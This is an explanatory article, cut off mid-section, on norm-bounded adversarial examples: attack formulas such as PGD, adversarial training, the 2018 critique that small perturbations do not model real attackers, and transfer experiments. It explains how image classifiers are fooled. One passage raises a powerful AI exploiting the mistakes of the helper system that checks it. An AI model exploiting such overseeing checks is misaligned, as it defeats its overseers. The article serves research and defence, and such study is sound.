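# The persistence of norm-bounded adversarial example research after its relevance was questioned

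## What a norm-bounded adversarial example is and how it became the standard problem

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The usual example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, is a photograph of a panda. An image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories) labels the photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the brightness of the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier no longer labels it a panda.

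Researchers began studying attacks of this general kind in the mid-2000s, on spam filters. From about 2014, a much larger literature grew up around image classifiers and one version of the problem. In that version, the attacker may change the image in any way, as long as the change stays below a fixed limit under a norm, a simple mathematical measure of size. The resulting image is a norm-bounded adversarial example.

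Critics inside the field have argued since 2018 that this limit has little to do with attacks on deployed systems. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) described most defence papers as studies of "abstract, toy games". New work on the norm-bounded problem still appears, including *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks that come with mathematical guarantees. The problem's persistence is therefore a test case for how fast academic researchers leave a problem after people in their own field have questioned it, and for whether benchmarks, pressure to publish and the length of a doctorate explain the delay.

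### Why there is a size limit at all

In a 2018 talk on their paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave two definitions of an adversarial example. They labelled the first, an input crafted to fool a neural network, correct but hard to formalise. They labelled the second, a misclassified input $x'$ with $|x - x'| < \varepsilon$ for a given input $x$, incomplete but easy to formalise.

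The broad definition is hard to formalise because deciding whether an altered picture has fooled a classifier requires knowing what the picture now shows. A program that could always tell would itself be a perfect classifier, which nobody has. Limiting the size of the change avoids this problem. If the change is small enough, the picture presumably still shows what it showed before, so a computer can count any new label as a mistake without asking a person. The rest of this literature relies on using a size limit in place of human judgement.

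### Measuring the change

Take a colour image of 32×32 pixels, the format of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. To a computer it is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1; *Foolbox* (2017), an early software library for attacks, builds the rescaling into its distance measures. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the list of changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, name three measures of its size in wide use:

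- The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many values changed: $\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}$.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance: $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value: $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the ceiling on whichever norm the researcher has picked: $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$.

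Suppose the norm is $\ell_\infty$ and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. A value of 120 on the 0–255 scale may then end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may only go as low as 0 and as high as 11. Nothing limits how many values move, so all 3,072 may move at once. If every one of them goes to its limit, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is

$$\sqrt{3072 \times (8/255)^2} \approx 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74,$$

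and no change within the budget can be larger than that in the $\ell_2$ sense.

Turning one black pixel white and leaving the rest of the picture alone changes three values by 1 each. The $\ell_2$ size of this change is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, almost the same as for the previous alteration. Its $\ell_\infty$ size is about 32 times the budget, while its $\ell_0$ size is only 3, compared with 3,072 for the previous alteration. Choosing a norm means choosing which alterations count as small, and nobody involved claimed that any of the three norms matched human eyesight. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity and declined to say which was best.

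*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such faint changes do damage. Suppose a model multiplies each of the $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights raises every value that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. These small changes all push the total the same way, so it moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With the numbers above, that is about $96m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are of similar size, such changes typically move the total by only about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or $1.74m$. The deliberate change moves the total about 55 times as far, and this ratio grows with the size of the image.

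Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. One of their experiments supports this. Networks trained on images with random noise of the permitted size still misclassified 86% to 90% of deliberately altered digits. Training on the deliberate alterations reduced the error to 17.9%.

### What the attacker knows

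A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The norm and the budget cover the last of these. On knowledge, the usual assumption is white-box access: the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights $\theta$. In practice this means that the attacker can compute

$$\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),$$

the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss $L$ is a number that rises as the model's answer for the true label $y$ gets worse, and the gradient shows, for each of the 3,072 values, whether brightening or darkening it would make the answer worse.

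The white-box assumption comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle (1883) holds that a designer should expect the enemy to know how the system works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning and adds that a defence which survives a white-box attack also survives an attacker who knows less, while the reverse does not hold. Carlini and Wagner called the assumption realistic, since an attacker who can only query a model may train a copy of it, attack the copy and use the result against the original. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) instead lists unrestricted access to the model among the field's "somewhat unrealistic assumptions". Athalye and colleagues (2018) also complained that papers used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" to mean slightly different things.

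### Attack and defence in one formula

With a budget and a gradient, an attack is a short recipe. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image $x$.
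2. Compute the gradient at the current image $x^t$ and keep only its sign, plus or minus, for each value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction of that sign, so that the loss rises.
4. Apply the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$, where $S$ is the set of permitted changes: pull any value that has gone beyond the budget back to the edge.
5. Return to the second step and repeat.

For example, suppose one value in an image begins at 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, and the random start puts the value at 125. Two upward steps take it to 127 and then to 129, which is above the limit of 128, so the projection returns it to 128. If changes elsewhere in the image then flip the gradient's sign, the next step takes it to 126. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the same idea with a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

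Adversarial training is the matching defence. It means training the model on adversarial examples generated during training, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to make the average loss on the altered images as low as possible. The program runs PGD on a batch of images, updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals, and goes on to the next batch. With seven attack steps, each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

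Researchers score models by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Brau and colleagues define an ideal version. A classifier $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust at $x$ if every input within distance $\varepsilon$ gets the same label as $x$, and its robust accuracy is the probability that $f$ is both right and $\varepsilon$-robust at a randomly drawn input. This is hard to compute because it depends on every input within that distance. Even an attacker who may use only whole brightness levels has up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, which makes about $10^{3780}$ candidate images. For common network types, an exact check is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as networks grow.

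Researchers estimate robustness by running an attack and counting the images the network still classifies correctly, which gives only an upper bound because a stronger attack might cause more errors. At a fixed budget of 8/255, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method to 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. On unaltered images it scored 87.3%, against 95.2% for a similar network trained only on clean images, so the protection also reduced ordinary accuracy by about eight points.

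An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works, and often lowers the reported upper bound on robust accuracy. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer, which gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

### Two origins

The security line of research is the older one. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; presented at a conference in 2013) started from people who already had a reason to cheat a classifier, those who spread malicious PDF files. The detector in its experiment counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Adding material to a PDF is easy, but removing it tends to corrupt the file, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, up to a maximum $d_{\max}$. The attack followed the gradient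 of the detector's score and brought the file back to the boundary whenever it went beyond $d_{\max}$, which is essentially PGD.

Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who did not know the detector's weights and trained a substitute model on 100 files did only slightly worse. Biggio and colleagues held that the right distance measure depends on the application and should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. Their experiment limited the number of keywords the attacker could add. For a spammer, the limit might be the number of words they can change before the message stops making sense.

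Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial example", came from the study of generalisation, that is, of how a network handles inputs it has not seen. People had assumed that an input very close to a training example would at least get the same label. To test this they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network $f$ give an image $x$ some other label $l$:

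$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l,\ \ x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

They found a hardly visible adversarial change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely readable left a network 51% accurate, while changes computed for that network, with a spread of about 0.06 on the 0–1 scale, reduced its accuracy to zero. The result was surprising only because the changes were so small. In *Wild Patterns*, a keynote on twenty years of the field, Biggio (2025) describes the deep-learning result as an independent rediscovery of his group's earlier finding.

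The image version became the standard through steps that each look reasonable. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search for the smallest change with a fixed limit, $\varepsilon$, on the size of the change. They reasoned that digital images discard everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so no classifier should react to changes below that. In the same paper, they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels, for handwritten digits, on the different ground that such images are nearly all ink or no ink and people can still read them after the change.

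Carlini and Wagner then adopted three norms, largely because earlier work had used them, and left the construction of a better metric to future research. Mądry and colleagues chose the $\ell_\infty$ limit, noting that others had already studied it as "a natural notion", and they too called richer notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future work. They also released their networks and invited others to attack them. By the end of 2017, a newcomer had a dataset, a perturbation budget, an attack, a training method and a published result to improve on. The leaderboard RobustBench later used the same CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in its rankings. These researchers had treated the norm as provisional, but anyone who replaced it would have been unable to compare their results with all the previous ones.

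### Three roles for one problem

Researchers have studied norm-bounded examples for at least three different purposes, and a single paper can shift between them. Mądry and colleagues open with autonomous cars, face recognition and malware, run their experiments on handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and suggest that "secure neural networks are within reach". These purposes need to be considered separately because evidence against one may not weaken the others.

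When the norm-bounded adversary is treated as a model of real attackers, the budget describes what some actual person would do, and robust accuracy measures protection against that person. Biggio's PDF attacker arguably fits this description. For images, the fit depends on whether attackers need the change to be invisible, whether they have to start from a particular picture, and whether they can get at the weights. If real attackers do not work the way the model assumes, a defence can gain twenty points of robust accuracy without protecting anyone.

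Carlini and eight colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and that a model robust under it is not necessarily safe under realistic conditions. They maintain that the problem is still worth solving because a model that is not robust under it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. The natural argument for this is that an attacker who may alter a picture in any way that preserves its content may also alter it very slightly, so a model that withstands the full range of alterations must withstand the slight ones.

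The argument is weakest in its assumption that an attacker can make these tiny perturbations. Someone who sticks a label on a road sign doesn't set individual pixel values and may never see the model's weights, so a model could fail the test and still be safe from that attacker. Even when the assumption holds, the argument only shows that a model that fails the test is unsafe. Experiments would have to show whether a model that improves from 46% to 60% on the test has also become harder to fool by other means.

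Norm-bounded adversarial examples can serve as a scientific test problem even when there is no attacker. Szegedy and colleagues' question about generalisation is one reason to study them this way, and Carlini and colleagues offer two more. The first is reliability. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find it. The second is the gap between people and machines, since a change that a person would not notice can reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to guessing.

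A test problem should be simpler than the real one, progress on it should be measurable, and its lessons should carry over. It doesn't have to be realistic. Biggio's keynote classes norm-bounded work among "toy problems with clear mathematical formulation". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also call it a toy problem. They find it worrying that the problem remains largely unsolved, because the questions researchers now ask about language models are harder even to state.

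## The argument that small perturbations do not describe real attackers

In 2018 several researchers inside the field asked which real attacker would need to keep the changes to an input small. Gilmer and colleagues gave the fullest treatment that July. Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain, a machine-learning research group, including Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce the fixed limit on the size of the change in 2014. Gilmer and colleagues criticised only papers that propose defences and justify them by security, not work that studies small perturbations for other purposes, such as understanding how networks generalise.

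They also returned to the broad definition of an adversarial example, which does not require the input to be a slightly altered copy of another input. Under that definition, what an attacker can submit depends on the situation, so they set out to classify the situations.

### Goals, knowledge and permitted moves

Gilmer and colleagues treat each situation as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker may want a specific error (a targeted attack, such as making the model classify a cat as a dog) or may accept any error. The attacker may have white-box access to the model, or may only be able to send it inputs and see its outputs, perhaps a limited number of times.

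The defender's task also depends on who moves first. If the attacker settles on a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. Norm-bounded defence papers usually assume that the defender moves first, so the model has to withstand every method that anyone invents later. Spammers and spam filters, by contrast, repeatedly adapt to each other.

The argument depends mostly on what the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases and look for a realistic scenario for each.

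| What the attacker may submit | Scenarios found |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a given input, with changes that no person can detect | None |
| Content-preserving perturbation: a given input, changed in any way that leaves its content intact | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter; posting intimate pictures of a particular person past an image filter |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that would look or sound real to a person | Walking past face-recognition cameras in disguise while guards watch; hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
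| Content-constrained input: anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware, objectionable uploads to social media |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Someone who pirates a boxing match only has to keep it watchable. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. Spammers who send advertisements as images create them from scratch, so there is no original image for them to resemble.

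Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes invisible. Subtle changes help some attackers deny the attack more easily or keep it going for longer. But if a defence blocks only invisible changes, an attacker can still make a visible one or start from a different picture.

They then compared this classification with the rules in well over fifty defence papers. In nearly all of them, the attacker received a picture drawn at random from the dataset and could make any change up to $\varepsilon$. These rules most closely match the top row of the table, the only row without a scenario.

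A failed search is weak evidence by itself. Gilmer and colleagues called their scenarios sketches and allowed that a realistic case might still turn up, and a candidate appeared within three months. In *Alignment Newsletter #28* (Shah, 2018), a digest of AI safety research, the contributor Dan Hendrycks pointed to people who alter their own photographs so that Facebook's face detectors fail. These people want the picture to look the same, but the "attacker" here is a user protecting their privacy, and a more robust classifier would work against them.

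### Stop signs, number plates and cheques

Defence papers mentioned real systems, usually in a sentence or two of the introduction. For each example, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose a small perturbation.

- **Stop signs.** An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. None of these takes any knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a car that depends on seeing every one of them is unsafe anyway.
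- **Number plates.** If a driver alters a plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, a person may review the photograph, and anyone wrongly fined can go to court. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs defeats the human reviewer as well.
- **Cheques.** A cheque that a machine reads as a larger sum still has to get past a bank teller who looks at the image. Ordinary forgery looks more attractive.
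- **Face recognition at a checkpoint.** Printed glasses may fool the software, but a good prosthetic mask fools the software and the guard.
- **Malware.** Its authors can rewrite their code freely as long as it still works, and the sophisticated ones already encrypt it. They have no reason to start from a random malicious file and change only a few of the features that a detector counts.

Gilmer and colleagues also proposed a check they called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the network makes a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this, because each made some errors on ordinary pictures. Many made more errors than an undefended network, including the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had an error rate of 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for the undefended network. An attacker submitting random test pictures would need about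 8 tries on average to find a mistake in the defended network and about 21 in the undefended one.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, and the paper presents his view in a separate subsection. He argued that an attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and that the error rate on random pictures measures none of these. The images that his fast gradient sign method produces are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet they reliably fool most undefended models.

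Goodfellow would weigh the two error rates by how often an attacker is present. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker who uses the norm-bounded attack. The defended network is the better choice when

$$p\,(r_d - r_u) > (1-p)\,(a_u - a_d),$$

where $a$ is accuracy on unaltered images, $r$ is accuracy under attack, and the subscripts mark the defended and undefended networks. Take the figures of Mądry and colleagues and suppose that the undefended network gets nothing right under attack. The condition becomes $45.8p > 7.9(1-p)$, or $p > 0.147$, so about one input in seven would have to come from such an attacker. For another defence, in a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reprint, the threshold is 7.1%.

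This is a sensible way to choose between two networks once the designer knows what the attackers do. It doesn't help settle the dispute between Goodfellow and his co-authors over whether attackers would use norm-bounded changes at all.

### The size limit errs in both directions

In the keynote talk *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, Evans (2018) pointed out that using a size limit in place of human judgement assumes that the two agree. But the limit can reject harmless changes and accept harmful ones.

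Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image by one pixel, which they expect to be a large change in every $\ell_p$ norm for most images. If a 32×32 color image is black on the left half and white on the right, shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black, so 96 values change by 1 each. A person would hardly notice, but the $\ell_\infty$ size of this change is 1, about 32 times the budget of 8/255. Its $\ell_2$ size is $\sqrt{96} \approx 9.8$, more than five times the largest $\ell_2$ change that the same budget permits.

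The opposite error is to allow a change that alters the correct label. Evans reported using an $\ell_2$ limit of 3.0 for handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels. Turning nine pixels from black to white is a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of exactly $\sqrt{9} = 3$, which is within that limit. Drawing a bar nine pixels long and one pixel thick leftwards from the top of a thin 1 can make it a 7, yet a classifier that still labels it 1 counts as robust. Later experimenters named this fault excessive invariance.

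At 8/255, a perturbation can change the true category of a colour photograph, but the example has to be somewhat contrived. For instance, a numeral eight brightness levels lighter than the grey card behind it disappears if every pixel of the numeral darkens by eight levels. Ordinary pictures of ships and frogs are unlikely to change category, so this half of the objection applies mainly to digits and to larger perturbation budgets.

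Changing $\varepsilon$ does not make the distance limit match what people notice, because a tight limit excludes changes that nobody would notice and a loose one admits obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues reprint a figure by Wang and Bovik in which pictures at the same $\ell_2$ distance from an original look very different. Sharif and colleagues also examined this mismatch between distance and appearance in 2018.

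Gilmer and colleagues tested their argument on the strongest digit classifier of the time, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer's team left the pen strokes and all pixels within two steps of them unchanged, and altered the rest of the background freely. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. The team then drew a line at a random angle across each digit, without access to the model's weights. Half of the time, this produced an error within six attempts.

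A defender of norm-bounded work could fairly object that nobody had trained the network for this. Gilmer and colleagues expected the result for that reason, and they claimed that further progress under the standard rules would be unlikely to stop such attacks.

### What Gilmer and colleagues recommended

They suggested that in future papers researchers either keep the security motivation and study a realistic attacker, or keep the norm-bounded problem and give a different reason for studying it, most likely a scientific one. They found the second option appealing for machine-learning researchers, since an error that an optimiser finds is still an error worth removing.

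They asked that papers framed around security cite at least one real system as motivation, describe how the attacker gets a starting input, and explain why any loss of ordinary accuracy is acceptable. Their example was an older study by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who had noticed that spammers misspell the words filters look for and built a filter to handle those misspellings. That filter still made mistakes in the worst case, but it addressed something spammers were doing at the time.

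They also suggested measuring progress without a norm, by collecting families of changes that preserve a picture's content, training on some of them and testing on the others. They pointed out that a defence can sit outside the classifier. For example, a voice assistant can announce each command it receives, and a phone can check the depth and heat of a face as well as its appearance.

### When the objection was available

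Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, had spoken two months earlier, on 24 May 2018, at a workshop attached to one of the main academic conferences on computer security. He listed three problems with the small-distance definition. First, every model that draws boundaries between classes has inputs close to a boundary, so every model has adversarial examples. Second, the limit on the attacker's strength is very unnatural. Third, the definition values all adversarial examples equally, although some take much more effort to find than others. He showed figures for one query-only attack on CIFAR-10 in which a success took about 60,000 queries on average, while the twenty that took the fewest averaged about 16,000.

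Evans preferred to define an adversarial example by behaviour. An altered input $x'$ counts if the classifier gives it the label the attacker wants and $x'$ still does what the original did, $\mathcal{B}(x') = \mathcal{B}(x)$. For malware, one can check the behaviour by running the file. His group mutated 500 malicious PDF files at random, opened each variant in a virtual machine and kept those that still did harm. Inserting one particular element was enough to get 162 of the 500 past a detector. By his count, six papers at the workshop used the small-distance definition and three used one based on behaviour.

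*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, September 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on the size of perturbations. Defenders would submit a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers would get its code and weights and could submit any picture. If every human judge saw a bird and the model confidently answered "bicycle", the defence would be broken. To stop models from always abstaining, the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. A defence that survived for 90 days would win half the prize money.

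Goodfellow and Carlini, who had both done much to establish the norm-bounded problem, co-wrote the paper with Catherine Olsson and others. On 26 March 2019, Olsson published *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. She distinguished the two ideas in her title and thought that machine-learning experts usually understood the difference, while journalists and policy people often missed it. One reader doubted that the experts were so clear, writing that many papers on imperceptible changes gave no research motivation, perhaps because their authors believed that reviewers wanted a security story.

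Later in 2019, Gilmer and Hendrycks urged the field to stop fixating on small gradient-based changes and to build harder and more varied test sets. They described norm-bounded robustness as "mostly detached from security and real-world robustness". A student starting a doctorate in 2020 could have read these criticisms before choosing a topic.

### The replies

Defenders of the problem had three main answers, and they do not all meet the same objection.

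One defence of norm-bounded research is that a model must withstand small changes to withstand larger ones. Carlini and eight colleagues relied on this argument in 2019, and it does address security. But the norm ball is only one of many necessary conditions, and the argument gives no reason to study it over the others. A model that withstands every content-preserving change must also withstand a one-pixel shift, a rotation and a line drawn across the picture, all of which attackers can make without knowing the model's weights. Gilmer and colleagues used the same logic to recommend starting with random transformations, since a model that fails against those will certainly fail against deliberate ones.

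The order would matter less if researchers could meet the conditions one by one without losing earlier gains, but that may not be possible. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites work by Tramèr and colleagues in which robustness to one type of change traded off against robustness to another. If that holds generally, a model that scores better on the norm-bounded test may score worse on a test of changes that matter more to attackers.

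Another answer is that security designers routinely assume the worst about attackers. This supports assuming white-box access, but not limiting the size of the perturbation. The worst-case attacker in this literature knows every weight in the network but is not allowed to shift the image by one pixel. Evans compared this with ordinary systems security, where threat models cover an attacker's capabilities, motivations and rationality. His slide listed only "white-box, black-box" for adversarial machine learning.

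Anyone who takes worst-case reasoning seriously should therefore end up with something like the bird-or-bicycle contest, which kept the white-box attacker and dropped the limit on perturbation size. There is also a case for assuming a weaker attacker. Gilmer and colleagues quote an older warning by Huang and co-authors that it may be too pessimistic to assume an attacker who knows everything. For instance, a website can ban someone after the first prohibited upload.

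The remaining answer is that a narrow formal problem lets separate research groups compare results. This would be harder in the contest proposed as an alternative in September 2018, where every attack needed a panel of human judges and the organisers therefore planned to accept at most ten a day from each team. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a formal problem has this advantage, and took the number of papers on the $\ell_p$ problem as evidence of how much measurable rules encourage follow-up work. The anonymous forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* makes a similar argument more bluntly, saying that the problem is popular because it is fun, fits in one short equation and requires no knowledge of any application.

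This is a good reason to study the problem as science, but it does not support the claim that a defence protects a deployed system. In a footnote, Goodfellow called small-norm research useful basic research that might bear on security later. Hendrycks took a position in between, regarding much of the norm-bounded work as a simplified subproblem that researchers would solve before moving to realistic ones.

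Both positions depend on solutions to the toy problem carrying over to other threat models. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his 2014 co-authors hoped for this when they set the problem, but it had not happened by 2018. The best defences optimised the norm-bounded measure directly and did not seem to help under other threat models.

Results also proved harder to compare than the formula suggests. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame a decade of slow progress partly on researchers who pursued target metrics without rigorous, standardised evaluation. They call for objectives that are simpler and easier to measure, which gives some support to studying narrow problems, provided that researchers measure them properly.

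### Whether AI safety researchers thought it worth their time

People concerned about long-term AI safety took an early interest in adversarial examples. In February 2017, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* recommended the subject as a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term. By October 2018, Hendrycks was calling the paper by Gilmer and colleagues his favourite of the year because it countered media coverage and laboratory publicity that treated adversarial examples as a sign of "doom".

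GreaterWrong's *Adversarial Examples*, an index of posts from LessWrong and related forums, lists later assessments that differ widely. John Maxwell, who posted *The Goodhart Game* in November 2019, was unsure that the topic was a good use of his time. Safety researchers often compared adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once somebody optimises for it. Maxwell thought the comparison was loose, because in the Goodhart case an AI system searches many options for the one that scores best, and no adversary has picked the options. With adversarial examples, it is as if the system had only two options and an adversary had chosen one to deceive it.

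Maxwell also extended the test set attack. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and an attacker has another that is right 99.9% of the time, with unrelated errors. When the two disagree, the first is wrong about ten times out of eleven. The attacker can therefore find errors by searching for disagreements, without perturbing any input. On this view, solving adversarial examples completely would require a classifier that never errs, which is too much to ask of a subfield.

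Others valued the topic for reasons that do not depend on a human attacker. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (April 2024), Zack Davis was most interested in adversarial examples as a sign of how little people understand the systems they build. In the title of an August 2024 post, Stanislav Fort described attacks on computer vision as "a baby version of general AI alignment".

The attacker FAR.AI had in mind was a powerful AI system, not a person putting a sticker on a stop sign. Many plans for aligning such a system use a second, helper system to score or check its behaviour, and the powerful system may learn to exploit the helper's mistakes. It would not be limited to small changes. FAR.AI's researchers had already trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go player, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The program won through the moves it played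 rather than by making small changes to KataGo's input.

They took robustness very seriously for these reasons but still did not recommend more of the usual research. They estimated a 20% chance that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI with very large effects on society) and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. The field had made only modest progress despite a great deal of attention, so they were more excited by alignment methods that keep working when some components are exploitable, which few people were studying.

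## Experiments on whether norm-bounded robustness helps against anything else

Goodfellow and his co-authors hoped in 2014 that progress on small perturbations would carry over to other problems. Starting in 2019, several groups tested this by training a network against one kind of alteration, attacking it with another, and counting the errors.

### From one norm to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against two norms, $\ell_\infty$ with a budget of 4/255 and $\ell_1$ (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) with a budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8.

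These budgets permit very different changes. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker may move all 3,072 values by four brightness levels, a total $\ell_1$ change of about 48, which is six times the $\ell_1$ budget. An $\ell_1$ attacker may move seven values from 0 to 1, changing each by 64 times the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each network classified correctly. In the last column, the attacker picks whichever norm works better on each image.

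| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against $\ell_\infty$ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Against $\ell_1$ | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Against the stronger of the two for each image | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training against $\ell_\infty$, the norm that most defence papers used, carried over poorly to $\ell_1$, while training against $\ell_1$ carried over much better to $\ell_\infty$. A network trained against both did fairly well, reaching 61.1%. Even with no conflict between the norms, it could at best have matched the weaker of the two networks trained against a single norm, at 66.2%.

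$\ell_\infty$ training did worse against rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker move each picture by up to three pixels and turn it by up to 30 degrees. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network got about 9% right, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary network. Training on both $\ell_\infty$ noise and these movements raised accuracy against the better of the two attacks to 65.7%, but an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise lowered it to 56.0%.

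On handwritten digits, $\ell_\infty$ training at a budget of 0.3 didn't help against the other norms. The network scored 91.1% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but 12.1% against $\ell_1$ attacks, about the same as an undefended network's 12.4%.

Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned filters that ignore any pixel value below 0.3, the training budget. Most of a digit image is black background with a value of 0, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can raise every background pixel to 0.3 without affecting these filters. An attacker with a different norm can push a few pixels past 0.3 and activate the filters.

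The same filters also made the network look more robust than it was. At a pixel value of 0 the filters are off and their gradient is zero, so an attack that follows gradients can't tell which pixels to raise. The network was 78.1% accurate under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget, but 14.0% accurate under an attack that uses only the network's final answers instead of gradients. Researchers call this effect gradient masking.

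Tramèr and Boneh thought it somewhat unfair to call the filters overfitting, since the network did exactly what its designers trained it to do. That is a fair defence of the network, but it also supports the critics' point, because the filters help only against an attacker who stays within the 0.3 limit.

### Why one kind of robustness can cost another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in some cases no network can be robust under both norms. Their proof uses an artificial classification task with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals $y$, and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

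Suppose there are 10,000 faint features and $\eta = 0.02$. Each faint feature alone is almost useless, but their sum has the right sign 97.7% of the time. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift the average of every faint feature from $0.02y$ to $-0.02y$, but can barely move the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$, but can shift each faint feature by only 0.0002 if it spreads that budget over all of them.

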